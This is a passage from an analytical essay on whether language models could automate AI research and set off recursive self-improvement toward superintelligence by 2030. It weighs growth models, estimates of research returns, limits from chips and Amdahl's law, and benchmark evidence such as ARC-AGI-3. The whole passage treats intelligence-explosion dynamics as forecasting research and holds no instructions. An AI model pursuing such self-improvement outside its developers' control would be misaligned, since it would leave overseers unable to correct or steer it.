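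An increase from 15% to 36% would be large, and it comes from treating LLMs only as research tools, as Byrnes does. But 36% is still well short of 67%, even though the calculation behind it is generous. It assumes that researchers get the full speed-up immediately, that the people looking for alternatives to LLMs benefit as much as everyone else, and that the discovery takes no time to develop. Experiments also take computing time that faster programming doesn't remove.

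People who expect full automation can reply that all these studies tested a rapidly improving technology at an early stage. The agents stopped too soon, lost track of their budgets and forgot instructions. These failures look more like bad habits than the lack of an essential ability, and developers have trained many bad habits out of models. Kirgis and colleagues also say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its poor result in Epoch's experiment may understate what the company's internal models can do. Despite their results, Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

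Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses trends to make the case in *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026). He cites METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in spring 2026. A research project might take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Reaching that length would take about 6.4 more doublings. If each takes 135 days, as in 2025, models would reach it around autumn 2028, or in early 2030 at the slower historical rate of 210 days.

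This is the best argument that LLMs could find their successor before the end of the decade, but the timing is tight even if the trend continues. The faster rate leaves about two years to make the discovery and turn it into a superintelligence, and the slower rate leaves less than one. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with checkable results. A model that can work for 1,000 hours on a well-defined programming project may still give up on a good research idea too early.

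## Whether self-improvement would be strong enough to matter

If LLMs learn to do AI research without people, perhaps in 2028, the date of superintelligence will depend on how quickly they improve AI. Each improvement speeds up the next, but the easiest discoveries come first, which slows progress. A simple model from economics compares these two effects using a single number, r.

### A model with one number

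Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far:

S = E^r

If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good, while if r is 0.5, quadrupling the total effort makes it only twice as good. In general, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for S to double, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.

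Once AI does all the research, the effort per year is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much thinking on the same chips. The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work but has twice the workforce, and the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

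| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Years until 32 times better | Years until about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 years | 0.25 years | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 3.3 years | 9.9 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 31 | 1,023 |

At r = 2, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years. Nobody who uses the model expects infinitely good software, since something would stop the process first. But the software could improve enormously before then.

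The length of the first doubling matters too. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this model to AI and estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They expect full automation to cut that to a month or two, because a company that can train a leading model will be able to run millions of copies of it. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes 32 times better in about ten months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. That is roughly a year of progress at the recent pace, starting from AI that can already do AI research.

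### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The ratio is 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind it are questionable.

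Eth and Davidson put more weight on image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, each of which could plausibly double r. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

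Those figures come from years when researchers' supply of chips was also growing. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the number of chips stays fixed. That range covers every row of the table, so it is consistent with anything from a rapid acceleration to a slowdown.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) later estimated the return to research at about 1, in the middle of the range. They divide the growth rate of training efficiency, which was estimated to have roughly tripled each year, by that of research effort, which also roughly tripled. They count experimental computing as part of the effort, so they don't credit researchers with progress that came from extra chips. But the efficiency estimate dates from 2024, and newer ones are higher.

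### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to run experiments to test most of their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. A million extra AI researchers would have to share that computing.

To see how this could slow progress, suppose that effort per year is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the number of experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the researchers raises effort by only 41%. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 2 this factor is 1, so the acceleration in the first row of the table becomes steady growth. The square root is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues say an earlier attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute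 for experiments was inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing an experiment needs. If a discovery halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so a fixed supply of chips need not hold back progress. Abundant AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the result is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

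This reply works if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as their chips allow, more efficient training leads to bigger experiments rather than more of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that some of the best ideas need large tests.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what would happen if all new algorithms were like this:

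C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, an AI's capability is set by the lower of A, the quality of its algorithms, and T, the computing available for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until the developers get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that real research might avoid this limit, because researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs only because they expected to have them. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips could look for a different sort of algorithm, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do.

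OpenAI published data on its own research in *Research acceleration* in November 2026. Commenting on this data on LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One would expect this if chips limit the number of experiments, but it could also mean that each experiment had become larger, or that agents were using far more tokens to do the same work.

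### Fast growth and runaway growth

The simple model reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Toby Ord, a philosopher, examines this result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from a closely related equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the current level of ability, A:

dA/dt = k · A^p

The exponent p equals 2 − 1/r, where r is the same as above, so both models have their threshold at 1. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. In practice, AI improves in steps, and an AI that designs a better training method can't benefit from it until someone has trained a model that way. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, which can be seconds for a change to the software around a model but is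 months for a new pretrained model.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even one day, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the improvements are. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the score of the one before, starting from 2. The scores are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after two and a half years, about 4.3 billion. This is faster than exponential growth, because the score is multiplied by a larger number each time, but it never reaches infinity.

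For growth to run away, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If the generations take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so AI can't get through infinitely many of them in a finite time. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little. When generation times keep halving, adding one point per generation is enough.

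In economists' models, growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away had looked like a rare special case. Ord argues that it is the normal result when each round of self-improvement takes time. Eth and Davidson had suggested that AI could keep shortening its own training, for instance by using a 30-fold efficiency gain to make a training run three times shorter and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Ord agrees that the time between generations could fall a long way, but thinks it very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over the research, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

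None of this makes superintelligence by 2030 much less likely, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth. Eight six-month generations fit into four years, and if each made software ten times better, software would improve a hundred-million-fold. Ord himself points out that research running at ten times today's speed would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

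### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep its own progress accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They use measurements based on the Epoch Capabilities Index in place of the simple model's assumption that software twice as good does twice as much research.

In their data, doubling training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With a return to research of about 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles for progress to keep its pace. A 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if that single upgrade had made its research 15% more productive.

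The gain has probably been smaller. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues attribute all of this increase to the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which works out at 9% per point. At this rate, doubling the quality of the software raises research effort by only about 48%, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, as at r = 0.7 in the table. The loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

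The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam sees a much larger gap. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, says that on the best current data the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. Their formula multiplies three things:

strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of software progress

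The next table shows this formula's results for a range of values of two uncertain inputs. A loop with a strength of 1 is just strong enough to sustain itself, and Naam's range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

| Research speed-up from 16 index points | Strength if software efficiency triples each year | Strength if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
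| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true figure is 1.5 and efficiency triples each year, the loop needs to be about six times stronger, so Naam's range is reasonable.

But the Epoch AI reviewer cited earlier thinks efficiency is rising about tenfold a year. With a fourfold speed-up, that would already put the loop above the threshold. This combination is probably too generous, because it assumes research effort is still only tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a colleague from his team call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

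Some evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had progressed as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

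The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause for Anthropic's faster progress on Epoch's index, which doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason and coding agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Perhaps Anthropic later got the same one-time benefit from the same kind of training. If so, its acceleration is little evidence for or against the self-improvement loop.

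Naam gives another reason for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest models can handle with the length OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the 2025 pace. A delay of that length would move the earlier estimate for when models could handle a 1,000-hour research project from autumn 2028 to the second half of 2030, leaving almost no time for self-improvement before the deadline.

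Using today's figures as a forecast assumes that the loop will stay about as strong as it is now, which is the forecast's weakest assumption. As in the earlier example of automated engineering, the work left to people limits the speed-up. Research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work instantly, ten times as fast when it does 90%, and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. Because the last few tasks make the most difference, a loop that looks weak while people still do much of the work could become strong within a year or two. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per index point to keep rising. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

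By the same arithmetic, a permanent weakness in LLMs would limit how much they could speed up AI research. If 10% of the research needs something that LLMs can't do, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good they become at the other 90%.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert thinks that losses of this kind will prevent a sudden takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects friction to grow as companies add agents and computing power, keeping progress closer to linear than exponential.

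Lambert's first reason is that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and improving one can make another worse. He says more than 90% of the challenge in training a model after pretraining is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance. He thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together.

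His second reason is that adding agents helps less and less. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast, and 10,000 agents make it just under 10 times as fast. Lambert adds that copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He also doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day, and expects AI managers to have the same problem.

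A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues supports him on this. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers kept finding improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so better agents or a better way of organising them might do more.

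Lambert's third reason is that people will keep deciding who gets the chips, and AI companies are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars of computing to agents working alone. He admits this friction isn't large. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding agents also suggests that a company can move its resources quickly when it sees a benefit.

The losses Lambert describes could still leave room for very fast progress. If 90% of the work can be sped up (p = 0.9), Amdahl's law allows up to a tenfold speed-up, which would give Ord's decade of progress every year. Much depends on what is in the remaining 10%. Lambert himself says that AI could soon replace most remote workers, which is his everyday threshold for AGI. His argument counts more heavily against an explosion than against superintelligence by 2030.

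### More of the same, or something new

All these models measure software by how much computing it saves or how far it raises a benchmark index. They rely mostly on the history of one approach at a time, such as neural networks for recognising images or predicting text. The language data from 2012 to 2023 include the invention of the transformer, but only as a way of predicting text with less computing.

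A thousandfold improvement in this sense gives developers roughly what a thousand times as many chips would have given them, which is what they need if the ceiling on LLMs is due to cost. In the earlier example, a gain of 20 points on a test requires 10,000 times the computing. No company could buy that many chips, but software that was 10,000 times more efficient would produce the same gain on the chips it already had. If the first doubling of efficiency took one year, reaching that level would take about 13 years at r = 1 and less than three and a half at r = 2. Someone who thinks LLMs will stall only because further progress is too expensive should therefore become much less sure of the ceiling if r turns out to be well above 1.

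If LLMs lack an ability that extra computing doesn't supply, a stronger self-improvement loop would improve their other abilities but not that one. Running a chess engine 10,000 times faster gives it no knowledge of sport. Ord says similarly that AI with unlimited effective computing might still do badly at tasks whose results no program can rate. One measure of AI could then go to infinity while the AI remained worse than people at other things. He also says an intelligence explosion could end because even the best neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence the same chips could support.

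Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in one version of their model, which separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so AI could keep improving at making training efficient while its broad abilities improved slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

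They also suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise a benchmark score, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights during use. Such an algorithm could supply the missing ability and might amount to a new paradigm. Lambert is more doubtful, and worries that improving whatever companies can measure won't lead to the shifts needed for continual learning or world models.

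Estimates of r describe how quickly effort turns into further gains of a familiar kind, so they can't settle that disagreement. Someone who holds both claims because they think LLMs lack something essential can't treat a high r as evidence for superintelligence by 2030. They need a reason to think the research will find the missing ability, because a strong self-improvement loop could just as easily produce the best possible LLMs by 2029 and then run out of improvements.

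## What evidence would tell the possibilities apart

In 2028, LLMs that are about to stop improving might look much like LLMs that are about to become superintelligent, since both would have been improving for years. New results are easier to interpret if we separate three possibilities: LLM-based systems reach superintelligence by the end of 2030, they fall short but a successor reaches it by then, or nothing does.

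If no system is superintelligent by the end of 2030, the reason may be that LLMs have a ceiling and nobody has developed a successor yet. Or it may be that LLMs can reach superintelligence but need longer, perhaps until 2036 or 2050. The two cases would look the same at that point, but critics who say LLMs have a ceiling would be right only in the first.

### What a failure in 2028 would show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that LLMs reach superintelligence by 2030, a 20% chance that a successor does, and a 50% chance that nothing does. In 2028 LLMs still fail at open-ended research, much as the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested did. This person thinks such a failure had only a 20% chance if LLMs were going to be superintelligent by 2030, and a 70% chance otherwise. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting probability by the chance of the failure in that case, then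 divide by the sum of the three products, which is 0.55.

| By the end of 2030 | Starting probability | Chance of the failure | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs reach superintelligence | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 11% |
| A successor does | 20% | 0.7 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Nothing does | 50% | 0.7 | 0.35 | 64% |

After the failure, the chance of superintelligence by 2030, by either route, falls from 50% to 36%. Someone who holds both claims might still feel vindicated, because the chance of a successor has gone up. But it went up only because the LLM route became less likely. Getting no superintelligence by 2030 is still two and a half times as likely as getting it from a successor, the same ratio as before the failure.

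A proof that LLMs have a ceiling would lower that chance further by ruling out the LLM route, but it would not show when a successor will arrive. If a successor is as likely to arrive by 2030 in worlds where LLMs have a ceiling as in worlds where they are merely slow, its chance of arriving by then would be two in seven, or 29%. The chance of superintelligence by 2030 would also be 29%.

The failure does give a little evidence about why nothing might arrive. Suppose the 50% was split evenly between a ceiling with no successor yet and slow progress, and the failure was 80% likely with a ceiling and 60% likely without one. The new probabilities are then 36% for the ceiling with no successor and 27% for slow progress.

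### Why another record score says little

LLMs would probably keep setting records under all of these possibilities. Suppose another record on a benchmark index has a 95% chance if LLMs are on their way to superintelligence and a 90% chance if they aren't. Seeing one would then raise the probability that they are from 30% to 31%.

The best models also bunch together near the top of individual benchmarks. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models released up to March 2026. The top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, although their scores on graduate-level science questions were spread over 9.1 points. Amin also cites a finding that about half of all active benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier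 of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on these tests.

A score can also level off because the test contains faulty questions. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as mistakes and found that only 12 were genuine physics errors by the model. Leading models had scored as low as 30% on these tests. After the researchers fixed the faulty questions, scores rose as high as 94%, so the 30% was not evidence of a ceiling on LLMs' understanding of physics.

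Benchmark designers also choose tasks they can score, so they tend to leave out the kind of work critics expect LLMs to fail at. Once a benchmark becomes famous, companies train for it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest of François Chollet's puzzle sets, warns that even carefully built fixed puzzle sets lose their value as training data expands to target them.

A better test would give different results depending on which possibility is true. The table gives rough predictions for six candidate tests over about the next two years. The "successor" column assumes that LLMs do have a ceiling.

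| Test | LLMs get there by 2030 | A successor does | A ceiling, no successor yet | No ceiling, slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train LLMs on old text, or withhold a field | Larger models work out what is missing | They keep failing | They keep failing | They improve slowly |
| Teach LLMs an invented programming language | They soon write complex programs in it | Simple programs only | Simple programs only | Slow improvement |
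| Leave an LLM in a job for months | It keeps learning | It soon stops learning | It soon stops learning | Each new model learns for longer |
| Interactive puzzles | High scores | Low scores, if LLMs can't learn new rules | Low scores, if LLMs can't learn new rules | Scores rise over several years |
| Ask LLMs to invent a training method | They match the best human methods | They fall short, unless they are to invent the successor | They fall short | The gap closes slowly |
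| Look for a small non-LLM system that learns from far less data | Nothing in particular | One appears, perhaps very late | Early hints at most | Nothing in particular |

Most of these tests examine LLMs, so they can help show whether LLMs have a ceiling but not whether a successor is coming. Only the last test checks for a successor.

### Interactive puzzles

In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 looked like excellent evidence for a ceiling. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the games as a lowest common denominator of the novelty, ambiguity, planning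 and adaptation that agents face in real tasks.

Scores then rose from near zero to near 100% within a few months. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, and Google's and Anthropic's best models were close behind.

Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so it didn't win by trying everything. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't chosen for any skill at puzzles. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

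The result depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, it reached 99.9%. This gap is some evidence for Byrnes's view that a model's notes lose much of what it has worked out. But OpenAI's tools raised the score by keeping more of the reasoning, without changing the weights.

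These scores are strong evidence that LLMs can learn unfamiliar rules during use. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that LLMs can't develop many new concepts that build on one another, because the games are short and need only basic knowledge. ARC Prize points out that the games' rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, and it doesn't call Astra an AGI. If the games are a lowest common denominator, passing them shows only that a system has the minimum, even though failing them would show that it lacks something important.

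It is also hard to tell how much of the rise came from effort aimed at the test. In February, Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, but warned that scores would rise fast if big companies targeted it, according to a forecast quoted in a reply to intenex on the forum Hacker News. By July, a system built for the test had scored 100% on the public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The official test uses different games, but a company could still train on similar ones.

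Astra did less well on other measures. R&D World reports that it came third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's intelligence ranking, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Small models have also made little progress on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, although it scored 61.3% on the previous version of the benchmark. Whatever ability Astra has seems to appear rather suddenly as models improve, so a score near zero is poor evidence that LLMs will never do something.

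### Old text and withheld ideas

Byrnes predicts that an LLM whose training data contained no linear algebra couldn't learn it from textbooks in its context window. Several groups have run weaker versions of that experiment, usually by training a model on old text. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed the most ambitious version, training an LLM on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

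The early results are poor. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. One of its outputs suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but the model mostly imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the facts were related.

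In a more modest test, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, so it had never read about digital computers. They then showed it some Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. Every program it got right was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

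We would expect a model this small to fail at anything harder in all four worlds, so its failure does little to tell them apart. The trend as models grow would be more informative, and Levine and colleagues found slow but steady improvement with size. They planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed Talkie among the largest models of its kind.

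There may not be enough old text to make this test decisive. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If a model like that failed to invent relativity, few people would change their minds about the ceiling on LLMs.

Leaks of later text into the training data make the results harder to interpret. Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations because its training text included modern introductions and wrongly dated documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff reveals a leak. Leaked text could account for a model's success, but a failure is stronger evidence when the model had that help.

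Asking a modern LLM to pretend it doesn't know something isn't reliable either, and even hiding the names may not work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on pairs of rival theories, asking which one was a reinterpretation of the kind Einstein made when he replaced Lorentz's aether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when every name was replaced. On relativity it scored 100% in both cases, because it could recognise the theory from its algebra.

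To run the experiment with a model as large as today's best, developers would have to remove a field, and everything that depends on it, from modern text. Even removing numbers can mean discarding more than half of the text. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a language model could discover zero. They turned most numerals into words and deleted any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45% of their collection. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 on what remained, then on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20, never as a number by itself.

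The model couldn't do sums with zero, but it had no such trouble when Zeng and colleagues withheld a different digit, so the difficulty was specific to zero rather than to unfamiliar sums in general. It improved a great deal after further training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. A model that had learned English first needed about half as many examples as one that hadn't.

This pattern fits Byrnes's argument quite well, since the models failed with fixed weights and learned once the weights changed. It fits less well with his further claim that no way of updating an LLM's weights will be enough, although zero is a single concept, not a series of concepts that build on each other. The models were also tiny and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a modern reasoning model might do much better.

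In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that an LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the consequences, but that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the jump from experience to new assumptions (Zahavy, 2026). Developers could test both claims on the same model in a larger experiment. If the model failed both with and without the assumptions, the problem would be weak physics. If it succeeded without them, his claim that LLMs can't make the jump would be wrong.

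The marking needs care, because a model can make good predictions without finding the law behind them. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and the model produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each. Mullainathan was more impressed by the AI system that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. He called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

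### Invented languages and invented worlds

Python was as new to Talkie as an invented programming language would be. Researchers could set today's best models a similar task by designing a new language, giving them the manual and asking for programs that a computer can check. The language would need unfamiliar ideas as well as unfamiliar words. If it were just Python with the keywords renamed, a model could translate each line without learning anything.

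Some evidence suggests that this will be hard for LLMs. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa, but these models were fairly small and narrowly trained. Astra, by contrast, invented a compact notation while playing ARC-AGI-3 and used it to keep track of objects and plan moves. The notation resembled ordinary code and algebra, so it shows skill at adapting familiar ideas more than at learning foreign ones.

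An invented programming language is a good test only once. After researchers publish it, a company can generate millions of programs in it, keep the ones that run correctly and train on them. Its next model might then be fluent in that language without being any better at learning new ones. The designers would have to keep each language secret and write a new one for every round of testing.

*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a broader test of whether AI scientists with large computing budgets can infer the rules of an invented universe, or only simple consequences of things they have seen before. An invented universe avoids leaks because nobody has written about its physics. It may still resemble ours too closely, since people invent it.

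### Months on the job

Byrnes's argument is about learning that builds on itself for years, so a short test can't settle it. Published tests of agents are still short, and even those by Prime Intellect and by Kirgis and colleagues lasted only about a week.

Researchers have compared ways of updating a model as new subjects come up or facts change. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions adapt quickly to each stage but do worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning during use handles changing facts better but does worse when the rewards are noisy. These comparisons don't show what would happen to a system that worked in one job for six months.

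A company could test this by putting an LLM-based system to work in, say, its claims department and comparing it each month with a fresh copy of the same model given the same notes and files. If the fresh copy does equally well, everything the system has learned is in those notes and files. The company could also count how many attempts the system needs to learn each new kind of case. If the first kind takes 40 attempts and the tenth takes five, what the system learned earlier is helping it learn faster, provided the cases aren't getting easier.

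If Byrnes is right to worry about models that train on their own mistakes, the system should improve at first and later get worse as errors accumulate. Each new generation of models should instead keep improving for longer before it levels off if progress is slow but has no ceiling.

This test could also help reveal a successor to LLMs. A new kind of AI might start far behind LLMs at handling claims but need fewer attempts to learn each new kind of case. A graph of how fast each system learned would show that the new one was worth watching, even though it would rank last by final score.

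### A new training method, or a new kind of learner

Epoch AI's experiment with SDPO is the closest thing so far to a test of whether LLMs can invent a training method, and they fell well short of the human one. Once a method is published, later models can learn it from their training data, as they can an invented language, so the next fair test needs another good method that its inventors haven't published.

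If LLMs succeeded at open-ended research, two routes to superintelligence would become more likely, because an AI that can invent training methods might improve LLMs or replace them. If they still failed in 2028, both would become less likely. The earlier update assumed a 70% chance of failure in the world where a successor arrives by 2030. That makes sense if people are going to invent the successor, but someone who expects LLMs to invent it should use a much lower figure. With 30%, the new probabilities are 13% for LLMs, 13% for a successor and 74% for neither, so the chance of superintelligence by 2030 falls to 26%.

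The best evidence for a successor would be a small non-LLM system that learned a wide range of things from far less data than LLMs need. After the failure in 2028, the person in the example gives a 25% chance that a successor will be superintelligent by 2030. If a small system like this had a 40% chance of appearing by 2028 in the case where that is true, and a 10% chance otherwise, seeing one would raise the 25% to 58%.

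Nothing published so far comes close. The most suggestive work may be on small networks for the earlier ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' account of the competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), reports that 1,455 teams entered and that the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More*, a study of reasoning with tiny networks, won first prize for a paper, according to the ARC Prize website. But being good at one family of puzzles is a long way from learning to run a business or do physics.

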